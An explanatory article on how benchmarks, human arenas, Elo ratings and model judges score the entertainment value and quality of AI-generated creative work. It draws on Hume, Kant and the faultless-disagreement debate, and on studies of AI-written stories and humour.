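# Benchmark scores and taste: how entertainment and quality are judged in AI-generated work

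## What a benchmark score is and why creative work resists one

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed method for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies give different models the same tasks and compare their scores, usually on a public ranking called a leaderboard. Most of the well-known benchmarks cover mathematics, programming and factual knowledge. But people also use models to write stories, jokes and song lyrics and to make images and video, and leaderboards now rank models on that work too. People still disagree about whether a number can measure how good or entertaining such work is, largely because tastes differ.

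Scoring is easiest when anyone can check the answer. The product of 17 and 24 is 408, and a model either writes 408 or it doesn't. Here 408 is the ground truth, the answer or label against which a judgement counts as right or wrong. For programming tasks, the ground truth is a set of tests. The benchmark's makers write the tests in advance, then check whether the model's program passes them. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is one such benchmark, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 66 tasks, which a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. The company runs each task three times, and each run either passes or fails.

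A percentage from such a benchmark is fairly easy to interpret. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a benchmark of 161 questions about scientific images, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, with 64%. It lost the other 36% on questions that have right answers.

Even in programming, though, code can pass its tests and still be code that nobody wants to maintain. FrontierCode 2.0, one of the benchmarks that Artificial Analysis (2026) added to its overall index in October, therefore grades a code change on whether the software's maintainer would accept it. The gap between passing tests and being good is much wider in creative work.

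Suppose someone asks a model for an eight-line poem about the moon. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings and training data to AI developers, uses this request to show where checking runs out. The obvious checks are whether the answer is a poem, whether it has eight lines and whether it is about the moon. Now take a poem that begins like this:

> The moon is up, the moon is white,
> I see the moon most every night

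If the poem goes on in that vein for six more lines, it passes every check and gets a perfect score. The checks establish only that the model followed instructions, and a crude one that searched for the word "moon" would fail a fine poem about the moon that never used the word. According to Surge AI, readers of a poem care about originality, emotional weight, rhythm, imagery and surprise. There is no test suite for surprise, and two careful readers can disagree about whether the same eight lines contain any.

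### Where creative scores come from

Leaderboards for creative work draw on rule checks, computed measures, human raters, and models that stand in for human raters. The ground truth differs for each, and much of the argument over creative benchmarks is about which ground truth to use.

A rule check uses the instruction as its ground truth. It works well for line counts, word limits and rhyme schemes. These checks are easy to run and give the same result whoever runs them, but they cover only what the instruction specifies, as with the moon poem.

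A computed measure scores the work by formula, without a human judge. Two common ones for images are the Fréchet inception distance (FID) and the inception score (IS). FID uses an image-recognition network to convert a batch of generated pictures and a batch of real ones into lists of numbers, then measures the statistical distance between the two batches. IS needs no real pictures. It is high when the network recognises something definite in each image and many different things across the batch. For text, the usual tool is the embedding, a list of numbers that places passages of similar meaning near one another.

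The ground truth in these cases is a reference collection or a definition of closeness, not anyone's enjoyment. The reference can also be wrong for the purpose. The essayist Gwern, in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, points out that a text version of FID with ordinary web pages as its reference would reveal little about a chatbot, since a chatbot is meant to write unlike the average web page. (Gwern does see a use for embeddings in measuring how much a model's stories differ from one another.) Computed measures of 3D objects have a similar weakness. Ebert (2025), in *3D Arena*, criticises geometric measures because they miss how appealing an object looks, and image-based measures because they ignore its 3D structure.

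Ebert's remedy was to ask people. The 3D Arena website shows visitors two objects that different models made from the same picture and records which one they prefer. In about a year it collected 123,243 votes from 8,096 users on 19 models. The ground truth is then whatever the voters prefer, so it changes with who votes. Arena, the best-known voting site for language models, lets anybody take part. Surge AI instead hired screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and other experienced writers for its own leaderboard, Hemingway-bench, and it has a commercial interest in the view that such judges are worth paying for. The result also depends on what voters are asked. *Image Generators in the Arena* describes an early image leaderboard where members of the public chose the picture that better reflected the prompt, so someone could vote for one picture but like the other more.

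Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers often use a model judge, a language model that scores or compares works. Wu (2024), in *GPT 4Vision is a Human Aligned Evaluator for Text to 3D Generation*, had OpenAI's GPT-4V compare pairs of 3D shapes on criteria including texture, geometry and physical plausibility. EQ-Bench, a popular leaderboard for creative writing, has used a version of Anthropic's Claude as its judge. A model judge relies on its training and any criteria in the prompt (a written list of criteria is called a rubric). It has no ground truth of its own, and people decide whether to trust it by comparing its verdicts with human ones.

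A reward model is more specialised. Developers show it many pairs of works, mark which one a person chose in each pair, and adjust the model until it gives the chosen work the higher number. They can then use that number to score new work, or to train another model to produce more of what scores well. The ground truth is therefore past human choices, usually pooled from many people. Gwern complains that "preference learning" rarely learns anybody's preferences and instead predicts what is popular, while researchers tend to dismiss the people who chose otherwise as noise.

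### Marks and comparisons

Human raters and model judges can either score a work on a scale, such as giving a story seven out of ten, or make a pairwise comparison, in which they choose the better of two works without scoring either.

Marks contain more information, because they can show that both works are bad. But raters use the scale differently. Suppose a generous reader would give story A an 8 and story B a 7, while a strict reader would give them 4 and 3. Both readers prefer A, but if the generous reader sees only B and the strict reader sees only A, B wins 7 to 4. A benchmark can reduce this problem by having everyone read everything, which takes more time, or by correcting for each rater's average, which requires assumptions.

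Pairwise comparison avoids the problem, since the strict reader and the generous reader can both answer "A". But one of two dull moon poems still wins, and the result doesn't show that both were dull. Pairwise comparison also needs many votes. Nineteen models make 171 possible pairs, so even 3D Arena's total comes to only about 720 votes a pair if spread evenly. Hemingway-bench used both comparisons and ratings. Its writers made more than 5,000 comparisons without knowing which model had written each response, and also rated each response on overall quality and eight narrower qualities, including humour.

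### The Elo score

To get from thousands of separate votes to a ranking, most arenas use a formula that comes from chess, where Arpad Elo devised it for rating players. Each model has a rating R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B - R_A)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the chance is 1/2. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives about 91%, or odds of ten to one. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every model on a leaderboard would change none of the predictions, so a rating has no meaning apart from the other ratings on the same list.

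In chess, players' ratings move a little after each game. An AI leaderboard can instead take all its votes at once and find the set of ratings that makes those votes most probable, which statisticians call fitting a Bradley-Terry model. *Text Arena (Coding)*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a leaderboard that works this way. Its users ask for a website, see what two anonymous models have built, and vote. Developers commonly train reward models on the same equation, with the constant *e* in place of 10 and no division by 400. The reward model's output for a story is in effect a rating, and a difference of 1 between two outputs equals about 174 Elo points.

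A current example is AA-3D, an Artificial Analysis benchmark in which models build interactive 3D scenes for a web browser from 55 prompts. On November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 1,271 and its Claude Sonnet 5.5 second with 1,204, a gap of 67 points. Dividing -67 by 400 gives -0.1675, ten to that power is about 0.68, and 1/1.68 is just under 0.6. The formula therefore predicts that Fable's scene will win about 60 of every 100 comparisons with Sonnet's. That is a clear lead, but Sonnet's scene would still win about 40, so the scores don't show that Fable's scenes are simply better.

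The figures are also estimates. The 95% confidence interval, the range of ratings compatible with the votes, runs from 1,246 to 1,297 for Fable and from 1,176 to 1,232 for Sonnet. The ranges don't overlap, so Fable's lead is unlikely to be luck, but its size is much less certain. The nearest ends of the ranges are 14 points apart, which would mean a win rate of 52%, and the farthest ends are 121 points apart, which would mean 67%. Claude Opus 5.5 is third with 1,202, two points behind Sonnet, which is too small a gap to rank one above the other. Narrow leads are common at the top of leaderboards. Arena has listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527, seven points ahead of the next model, which gives it an expected win rate of 51%.

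It is unclear whose preferences the 60% describes. EconoTimes reports that "reviewers" choose between two scenes without knowing which model made them, but doesn't specify whether the reviewers are people or models. If they are people, the rating predicts what similar people would choose. If they are models, it predicts those models' choices, and applying it to human taste requires separate evidence.

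### Reliability and validity

Most of what can go wrong with a score is a problem of reliability or validity, two terms from measurement theory. Reliability is how closely the results agree when someone repeats a measurement or another judge makes it. Validity is how well the measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is reliable, but it gives the wrong weight every time. The line count of the moon poem is an extreme case, since every checker will get eight, but having eight lines is no evidence that a poem is good.

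Reliability is easier to examine than validity, because it only takes repetition. Running every VIALS-AA question three times is one way to check it, and Gemini 4 Carbon answered 103 of the 161 questions correctly on all three attempts. Examining validity requires some idea of what the score should measure, which takes judgement even when a benchmark's answers can be checked. When Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests in its index in October 2026, its figure for the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weights model (one that its developer offers for download) went from 3 points to 12. The company counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weights model, although its weights had not yet been released. Neither figure is a mistake, because the two sets of tests measure somewhat different things under the name "intelligence". The AI researcher Lambert (2026) argues more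 generally in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a clear but expensive method for raising scores, and a much less clear one for deciding which scores are worth raising.

The owner of the bathroom scale can find the fault by putting a known weight on it, but there is no such reference for how funny or moving a piece of writing is. The nearest substitute is what people say they prefer, and an overall preference score can hide differences in taste. The 60% for Fable could come from voters who each pick its scenes six times in ten, or equally from a divided public in which six voters in ten always pick Fable's scenes and the other four always pick Sonnet's. Both groups would produce the same 67-point gap, but in the divided one, four people in ten would do better to ignore the ranking and use Sonnet.

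## Liking, entertainment, quality and taste

A leaderboard vote records which story the voter chose, but not why. The voter may have enjoyed it more, found it harder to put down, or thought it better written while enjoying neither story. People often conflate these judgments in conversation, which does little harm when friends recommend films to each other. It does more harm when someone labels votes "quality", so a useful discussion of scoring has to define these terms first.

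### Four notions

Liking is a person's favourable response to a work. It is a fact about that person at that time, and the person is usually the best authority on it. If Ana says she liked a story, nobody can correct her by showing that the plot makes no sense, because she may agree about the plot and like the story anyway.

A work entertains someone when it holds their attention and they enjoy having it held. A car alarm isn't entertaining because nobody enjoys it, and neither is a warm bath, because it lets the mind wander. The enjoyment can include feelings that people would normally avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes David Hume's eighteenth-century essay on why audiences take pleasure in a tragedy that fills them with sorrow and terror. Entertainment also lasts for a time, so researchers can look for it while someone is still reading, and they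 have scales for how absorbed a reader becomes.

Quality is the merit that people claim for a work when they judge it. Someone who says "This story is good" is making a claim about the story, and implies that people who think it is bad are missing something. This definition leaves open whether any story really has quality. The philosopher Max Kölbel gives an example in *Faultless Disagreement* that shows how quality differs from liking. On Monday he believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and also that he prefers Matisse. He then looks at more paintings, and by Wednesday he no longer thinks that Matisse is better. He can now say that Monday's belief about Matisse was false but Monday's belief about his own preference was true. If "better" only meant "I prefer", he would have no reason to call the first belief false. Similarly, John MacFarlane (2006) points out in *Relativism and Disagreement*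 that speakers sometimes refuse to call a joke funny while admitting that it amused them.

Taste can mean preference or discernment. Preference is the pattern in what a person tends to like, such as a taste for westerns. Discernment is the ability to notice what is in a work and judge its merit well, and someone who loves westerns may have little of it. Hume illustrates discernment in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men try a barrel of wine and call it good, except that one tastes a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The company laughs at both men, but when they empty the barrel, they find an old key with a leather thong tied to it. Both men had correctly detected what was in the wine, whatever kind of wine they preferred.

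Knowing what other people will like falls somewhere between the two senses. Immanuel Kant observes in *On the Aesthetic Taste*, an extract from his *Critique of Judgement* (1790), that people say a host "has taste" if he knows how to please all his guests. The host is a good judge of other people's preferences, but that doesn't make him a good judge of poems. A reward model does roughly what the host does when it predicts people's choices.

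### Three awkward cases

A guilty pleasure is a work that someone likes and finds entertaining but judges to be bad. People can say "I love it and it's trash" without contradicting themselves, so liking a work is different from thinking it is good. Kant gives a similar example of a spiced dish that people call pleasant while admitting that it isn't good. His dish is bad because of its after-effects, but a soap opera can be a guilty pleasure because its viewers think it is badly written, even if it does them no harm.

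The admired novel that nobody finishes seems to be the reverse case, with high quality and low entertainment. It is harder to say whether readers like it, since someone might enjoy ten pages at a time and still give up by page 80. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) notes that people sometimes make judgements of taste on someone else's authority. A buyer who stopped at page 80 and calls the book a masterpiece is probably repeating what a critic wrote. A survey that asked a thousand such buyers whether the novel was great might in effect count a few critics' opinions many times over.

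Some jokes are funny only once. The words are the same at the second hearing, so if a joke's quality lies in its words, its quality hasn't changed, but it no longer entertains. Hume advises reading any important work more than once before judging it, because he thinks the first reading is hurried and confused, and some florid writing pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. That is sensible advice for poetry but unfair to jokes, which depend on surprise. Hume also writes that every work has a purpose and that critics should judge it by how well it serves that purpose. By that standard, a joke that works once has succeeded, though a novel that grips on first reading and bores on the second is harder to judge. Because entertainment depends on the occasion, test conditions can distort ratings. A rater who meets the same pun from four models in one afternoon won't find it funny by the fourth,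 and will give the fourth model an unfairly low mark.

### The argument against scoring taste

People who distrust creative leaderboards often say that taste is subjective and leave it there. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

- Premise 1: A score measures something only if there is a fact about it that does not depend on individual responses.
- Premise 2: Judgements of taste have no such fact behind them.
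- Conclusion: No score can capture taste.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. Hume describes a similar, earlier argument, which he attributes to a school of philosophy he goes on to oppose. According to that school, a thousand people can have different feelings about the same poem and all be right, because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. Opinions do refer to something else, so if the thousand people held different opinions about one matter of fact, only one of them could be right. The school concludes that looking for the real beauty of a poem is as pointless as looking for the real sweetness or bitterness of a food.

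Sweetness turned out to be a poor choice, because food scientists now measure it. Tasters compare a sweetener with sugar solutions of known strength until they find one that seems equally sweet, which is how sucralose came to be rated about 600 times as sweet as sugar. The figure depends entirely on human taste and would not apply to an animal without sweet receptors.

Loudness also depends on the listener. It is how strong a sound seems, while a microphone measures sound pressure, and two sounds at the same pressure can differ in loudness. A low hum at 100 hertz needs a level of about 64 decibels to seem as loud as a 1,000-hertz tone at 40 decibels. Researchers got such figures by having listeners match the loudness of one tone to another, and an international standard now records the averages for people with normal hearing. The standard would be different if people's ears were different,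 but loudness can still be measured.

These examples show that premise 1 is ambiguous. "Does not depend on individual responses" might mean that the fact would hold even if nobody ever responded to anything. On this reading premise 1 is false, because loudness and sweetness do depend on responses and people still measure them. Or the phrase might mean only that the fact doesn't change with any particular individual's response. Loudness meets this condition, because a listener with damaged hearing can be wrong about how loud a tone is for people with normal hearing. Premise 1 is much more plausible on this reading, but premise 2 then needs more support than it usually gets. For premise 2 to be true, judgements of taste must have no basis comparable to that of loudness, such as the settled response of some suitable group.

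Pain ratings count against even the more plausible reading. When a nurse asks a patient to rate pain from zero to ten, the patient's answer is the only evidence, and no panel of healthy people can overrule it. The ratings are still useful. If patients on a drug typically go from 8 to 3 and patients on a placebo go from 8 to 6, the drug works. The nurse can't easily tell whether one patient's 6 is worse than another's 5, just as it is hard to compare story scores from generous and strict readers. This difficulty in comparing people limits how the scores can be used, but plenty of measurement is still possible.

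The analogy with the senses is limited. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Hume, a critic who calls a work beautiful is endorsing it, whereas someone who calls ice cold isn't endorsing anything. Matching tones is enough to establish how loud a sound is, but a count of how many people chose a story leaves open whether they should have chosen it.

### Hume's true judges

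Hume begins his own reply with cases where nobody really believes that all tastes are equal. He thought that ranking John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, level with Milton was as wrong as thinking a molehill as high as a mountain. This is persuasive about Milton, but Hume concedes that people do treat tastes as equal when the works are close in merit, and most comparisons at the top of a leaderboard are close. He also thought it just as absurd to rank John Bunyan level with Joseph Addison, but many readers today would put Bunyan first.

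Hume then finds the standard of taste in the joint verdict of "true judges", who have good sense, a delicate taste like that of the two wine drinkers, practice in the art, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He still holds that beauty is a feeling in the mind, but he thinks it can have a standard because some minds are in a better state to have that feeling than others. He points out that nobody trusts a man with a fever to judge flavours. Similarly, people call the colour that a healthy eye sees in daylight the real one, even though colour is, in Hume's view, only an appearance to the senses.

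The usual complaint is that this definition is circular, because good books are the ones that true judges admire and true judges are the people who admire good books. Hume saw the difficulty and answered that whether a person has these five advantages is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. His answer works better for some of them than for others. Anyone can find out how many novels a critic has read. One could test delicacy by making small changes to a text and seeing who notices, and one can reduce prejudice by hiding the author's name. Good sense is harder to test without already knowing which judgements are sensible.

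According to the encyclopedia's article, more recent commentators see a regress where earlier ones saw a circle. The five marks identify judges without reference to their verdicts, but applying the marks requires further value judgments, such as whether a critic made the right comparisons or has enough delicacy. The key at the bottom of the barrel vindicated the wine drinkers. Hume says that general rules of art can vindicate a literary critic in the same way, but he never gives a clear example of such a rule.

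Even if a panel passes every test and prefers story A, a reader without the panel's training may enjoy story B more, and nothing so far gives that reader a reason to care what the panel prefers. Hume would point to Homer, who pleased Athens and Rome and still pleased Paris and London two thousand years later, as evidence that good judges pick out works that keep rewarding people. That record makes it reasonable to bet on Homer, but a story that a model wrote this morning has no such record. Whether trained readers today judge more consistently or more usefully than others is an empirical question.

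Hume also limits his standard by accepting that some differences in taste are blameless on both sides. In his example, a reader's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. He adds that people choose authors as they choose friends, for a similar temperament. He also excuses differences that come from the manners of different ages and countries. Scholars dispute whether Hume's judges are real people, who would differ in these ways, or ideal ones, who would always agree. If they are real people, a panel of twenty-year-olds and a panel of fifty-year-olds could both meet his conditions and still produce different rankings, and Hume says no standard can reconcile such differences.

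### Kant's demand for agreement

Kant sharply distinguishes the pleasant from the beautiful. If a man says that Canary wine is pleasant and someone corrects him to "pleasant to me", he accepts the correction. But in Kant's view, he would be ridiculous if he defended a poem by saying that it was beautiful for him. Someone who calls a thing beautiful judges for everyone and finds fault with people who disagree.

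For Kant, someone who calls a poem beautiful demands that others agree, rather than predicting from past experience that they will. A survey is therefore good evidence of how pleasant people find a wine, but it can't settle whether a poem is beautiful. Even if 90% of readers like the poem, the other 10% may be the ones who are right about its beauty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on aesthetic judgement makes the same contrast with cooking, where an expert knows what will please a certain kind of palate, and most human palates can't be mistaken.

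It is less clear why anyone should be entitled to make such a demand. Kant starts from the idea that pleasure in beauty is disinterested, meaning it doesn't come from wanting anything. Someone can admire a palace without wanting to own it or even wanting it to exist. Kant argues that since the pleasure doesn't rest on any private desire, the person must suppose that it rests on something everybody shares. But people can differ in more than their desires, since two readers who want nothing from a poem may have grown up with different poems. To explain what everybody shares, Kant proposes that the pleasure arises from a free interplay of imagination and understanding, faculties that all humans have. The encyclopedia's article calls that theory highly controversial and "not particularly plausible".

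The article still defends a plainer version of Kant's claim, that people who make judgements of taste treat some of those judgements as better than others. The philosophers Florian Cova and Nicolas Pain challenged even this in 2012 with surveys that asked people directly about correctness in such judgements. The article replies that people are often poor at describing their own practice, and that someone who says beauty is relative will soon insist that a piece of music is awful. This reply has some merit, since fluent speakers are also bad at stating the grammar they follow. But the thesis is difficult to test if contrary survey answers never count against it.

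Kant may be right that people who call something beautiful demand that others agree, but they could make that demand even if no judgement of beauty were ever correct. His account is most useful for defining quality, because it explains why calling a work good means more than reporting who liked it.

### Faultless disagreement

The modern debate is about whether two people can disagree about a matter of taste without either making a mistake. Kölbel calls a disagreement faultless when one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity thinks he isn't. Both have seen plenty of paintings and thought hard about them. Most people would say that neither is at fault.

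There is a short proof that this is impossible. Either Matisse is better, and Felicity believes something untrue, or he isn't, and Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken. The proof uses no facts about painting and would work just as well for a disagreement over whether sardines are tasty, which suggests that something in it is wrong.

A realist, who thinks there are facts about which painter is better, can accept the proof and add that nobody may ever find out who is mistaken. Kölbel objects that this ignores an obvious difference. Two people who disagree about the number of chairs in a room assume that somebody has miscounted and count again, but they don't do this when they disagree about sardines. A milder realist says that Olivia and Felicity have both reasoned impeccably but one of them still has a false belief. Kölbel finds it puzzling that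 a flawless method could lead to a false belief. Schafer (2011), however, argues in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* that realism is compatible with the kind of faultless disagreement found in matters of taste.

Another possible solution is to say that Olivia means only that she prefers Matisse, and Felicity means only that she doesn't. Then neither is mistaken, but they no longer disagree. MacFarlane compares them to a man who says "My name is John" and another who replies "My name is not John". But when someone says that a joke was funny, the natural reply is "No, it wasn't", which would make no sense if the speaker had said only that the joke amused him. MacFarlane adds that he disagrees with his ten-year-old self about whether fish sticks are delicious, and with any ten-year-olds he overhears praising knock-knock jokes, although he isn't talking to any of them.

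Kölbel's solution is to relativise truth to people's perspectives, so that a belief is a mistake only if it is untrue in the believer's own perspective. "Matisse is better" can then be true in Olivia's perspective and untrue in Felicity's. MacFarlane thinks this isn't enough to preserve the disagreement. If one person says at two o'clock that Joe is sitting and another denies it at three, both can be right, and they haven't disagreed, because they are talking about different times. Similarly, two people arguing about a joke wouldn't really disagree if each were judged by their own taste. MacFarlane therefore makes the accuracy of a claim depend on the taste of whoever is assessing it. The disagreement is then real because at most one speaker is right from any single standpoint, though which one is right depends on the standpoint.

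MacFarlane's theory can be checked against how people talk. In *Précis of Assessment Sensitivity*, a summary of his 2014 book, he explains that it usually agrees with its main rival about when a person may make a claim, but not about when the person must take it back. On his theory, a man who called fish sticks delicious at ten and now dislikes them should take that back. If "delicious" had meant "delicious to me now", the boy's remark would still stand. The debate remains open. *The nature of disagreement* (2021) rejects both the relativist account and the view that there is one absolute truth about matters of taste, and argues that the conflict lies in incompatible preferences.

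MacFarlane also offers a reason why people argue even if there is no shared truth to find. On his account, disagreement is uncomfortable, and the discomfort pushes people towards a common sense of humour or standard of taste, which is useful to share with those around them.

Premise 2 is false for a realist but roughly true for a relativist, who holds that "this story is good" has no single truth value that a leaderboard could report. But a relativist can still count some votes as mistaken. Kölbel describes a man who ranks one film star below another because he has forgotten what she looked like, and who would change his mind if he saw a photograph. He is mistaken by his own standards. A rater who skims a story and misses the twist is in the same position, and the organisers can discount that vote without taking a view on what makes a story good.

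### What a score can still measure

Who responds to a work, and how, is a matter of fact, so the argument against scoring does not justify a general ban. For example, the claim that 310 of 500 regular readers of crime fiction preferred story A is true or false, and another sample can confirm or undermine it. The same is true of claims about how long people kept reading or how many laughed.

Votes show which story people preferred, but concluding that "Story A is better" also requires a premise about whose response counts and under what conditions. Every leaderboard presented as a ranking of quality relies on such a premise, stated or not. Arena lets anybody vote, whereas Surge AI hired professional writers, so the two can rank different models first even if both collect and count their votes correctly. A vote can't settle whose response counts, because somebody would first have to decide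 who could take part in it.

People can still give reasons for choosing one group of judges over another. Hume observes that an orator speaks to a particular audience, and that a critic from another age or nation has to take up that audience's point of view to judge the speech fairly. By that standard, children's reactions should matter a lot in scoring bedtime stories, and using a panel of screenwriters would need some other justification. These reasons are weaker when the request is just for "a good story" and doesn't specify an audience.

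### Four endings for 25 stories

An experiment from City St George's, University of London, shows that these notions can differ in practice and are easy to confuse in a study. In *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos (2026) took the openings of 25 Japanese stories by professional and amateur writers and gave each four endings: the author's original, one written by ChatGPT-4 from a bare instruction to finish the story, one written by ChatGPT-4 from detailed instructions, and one written by a human author and ChatGPT-4 together, with the human selecting, editing and rewriting. In the summer of 2024, 58 readers, recruited for their background in Japanese literature or creative writing, ranked the endings of every story from best to worst without knowing which was which.

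First place earned 10 points, second 7, third 4 and fourth 1. Each reader therefore gave 550 points over the 25 stories, and if the four versions did equally well, each would average 137.5 points per reader.

| Ending | Average points per reader |
|---|---|
| Human and ChatGPT-4 together | 145.0 |
| Human original | 139.6 |
| ChatGPT-4, detailed instructions | 134.6 |
| ChatGPT-4, bare instruction | 130.7 |

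The differences are small. The top and bottom versions are 14.3 points apart, or about 0.6 of a point per story, and moving up one place is worth 3 points. Asano and Bastos found a statistically reliable difference between the collaborative endings and those from the bare instruction, but the collaborative endings' lead over the human originals could easily be chance. ChatGPT-4 is also an old model now, so the ranking is a poor guide to how current models would do.

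Asano and Bastos report that collaboration came highest for quality and lowest for originality. Originality is one basis for judging quality, especially in literary fiction, but the readers never scored it. The finding comes from two focus groups with seven participants in all, who described the collaborative endings as well structured, natural and "safe", but short on originality. Participants also complained of formulaic writing in the endings that ChatGPT-4 wrote alone, so the evidence doesn't establish that collaboration came "lowest". The discussions do support the claim that the same readers can find a text both polished and unoriginal, which a single overall score would hide.

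The spread of the scores may matter more than the averages. The human originals divided readers most, with some of the highest totals in the study and some very low ones, while scores for the collaborative endings stayed close to their average. The study's design may explain some of the low scores, since some originals were extracts from longer works and seemed to skip over events. But some participants said they ranked the original last because they disliked its style, and acknowledged that this was a matter of their own taste.

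The scores that Asano and Bastos treat as perceived quality also depend a good deal on how much readers liked the endings. Asking readers separately how much they enjoyed each ending and how good they thought it was would have helped to distinguish the two. With a single ranking, a reader who thought an ending was brilliant but couldn't stand it could put it last and give it 1 point, and so could a reader who thought it was incompetent.

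## How entertainment is measured

Researchers who want to measure entertainment itself ask narrow questions, such as how absorbed people were or how funny they found a joke, rather than asking for a single overall ranking as Asano and Bastos did. Companies more often look at behaviour, because they already have records of who finished a series and who paid for the next one.

### Absorption and enjoyment

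Many researchers measure absorption with a questionnaire that the psychologists Green and Brock introduced in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). Green and Brock call this state "transportation", in which a reader's attention, mental imagery and feelings all focus on the events of a story. A transported reader may not notice someone walking into the room.

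Their scale has 15 statements, each rated by readers from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much), so totals range from 15 to 105. Eleven of the statements suit any story. They cover, for example, how easily readers could picture the events, how much they wanted to know the ending and how far the story moved them. Some of these are scored in reverse, such as noticing activity in the room or finding that one's mind had wandered. The other four statements cover how vividly readers imagined particular characters, so researchers rewrite them for each story.

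Green and Brock developed the transportation scale to study how stories change beliefs, not to measure entertainment. They used a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping mall, and scores ran as high as 99. A reader could score 99 on that story and hate reading it, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the reader was entertained. The scale also includes an item on whether the events changed the reader's life, which even an entertaining farce is unlikely to do.

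Scores for different media are hard to compare. In *Transportation into Audio-visual Narratives*, researchers gave 125 people the same story as either text or film and found that their answers grouped together differently in the two formats. A film and a short story with the same total score may therefore not have absorbed people equally.

Appel, Malecki and colleagues, in *I, ChatGPT*, used a short version of the scale alongside separate questions about enjoyment. They asked 100 German students to write the most entertaining story they could in up to 400 words, each on a different subject, such as a creative saleswoman. In September 2023 they gave the same 100 requests to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Each of 380 people read one of the 200 stories, and nobody mentioned AI to them until the end of the survey.

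| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Students' stories | ChatGPT's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 4.90 | 4.65 |
| Enjoyment (for example, "fun to read") | 4.89 | 4.94 |
| Appreciation (for example, "thought-provoking") | 3.59 | 3.59 |
| Novelty | 3.99 | 4.08 |

Only the gap in transportation was statistically reliable, and only just. ChatGPT's stories scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than the students', with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.41. For enjoyment, the interval ran from 0.24 in ChatGPT's favour to 0.17 in the students' favour. The two intervals overlap, so ChatGPT's stories may have been less absorbing but just as enjoyable, or they may have been slightly worse on both measures, by about 0.1 standard deviations.

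Transportation and enjoyment had a correlation of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation. This is a strong relationship, but it leaves about half of the variation in enjoyment unexplained. Appel and colleagues attribute most of the transportation gap to personal pronouns. Words like "I" and "my" made up 2.8% of the students' text and 0.2% of ChatGPT's, and readers felt more absorbed in stories with more pronouns. This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by rewriting the same story with and without a first-person narrator.

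The design works for comparing two groups of stories, but not for ranking individual ones. With 380 readers for 200 stories, each story had about two readers, too few to tell whether a high rating was due to a good story or a generous reader.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and the human authors were students, so these results are mainly of historical interest. *Can AI Tell Good Stories?* (Chu and Liu, 2024) also found that ChatGPT's stories transported people less than human ones, although they were about as persuasive. People rated stories lower when they were labeled as AI-written, regardless of who wrote them. But Appel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Raffloer and Green in which readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students.

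All these studies also depend on what readers report after they finish. Someone who was bored for nine minutes and delighted by the last line may remember the whole story as delightful. Asking readers during the story would reveal their boredom, but it would also interrupt the absorption the researchers want to measure.

### The New Yorker caption contest

Funniness is easier to measure, partly because a joke takes only a few seconds to read. The largest source of data is a contest in *The New Yorker*, which prints a cartoon without a caption every week and invites readers to supply one. Each cartoon receives more than 6,000 captions. Visitors to a website rate them one at a time as "unfunny", "somewhat funny" or "funny". An algorithm shows higher-rated captions more often, so most of the votes go to likely winners. According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult tests for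 language models, some captions get a few dozen ratings and others a few thousand. The ranking is therefore more reliable near the top.

Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) published eight years of these votes in *Humor in AI*, with more than 250 million ratings of 2.2 million captions. On a scale where 1 is "unfunny", 2 is "somewhat funny" and 3 is "funny", the average rating is 1.21, which means that at least 79% of ratings are "unfunny". Even the top ten captions average 1.82, below "somewhat funny". These low ratings matter for the tests that researchers have built from the captions.

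*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) turned the *New Yorker* caption contest into three tests. A model has to match a caption to its cartoon, pick the better of two captions, and explain why a caption is funny. The second has become a common test of whether a model has a sense of humour. *Anamnesis* (2026) reproduces a pair of captions for a cartoon in which an estate agent seems to be talking to a buyer. In caption A, the agent admits that the local schools are poor but promises a first-rate trauma centre. Caption B, the right answer, is "If we time it right, I can get you in this house today." A reader who prefers A may be missing something in the drawing or may have a different sense of humour, but the test counts A as an error either way.

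Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models an easy and a hard version of this test in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*. The easy version pairs a top-ten caption with one ranked between 1,000 and 1,009, while the hard version pairs a caption ranked in the thirties with one ranked between 300 and 309. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy on both.

| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
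|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with instructions and examples | 67% | 54% |
| GPT-4o after training on contest votes | 82% | 63% |
| Five human experts, on average | 78% | 62% |
| Best of the five experts | 85% | 68% |

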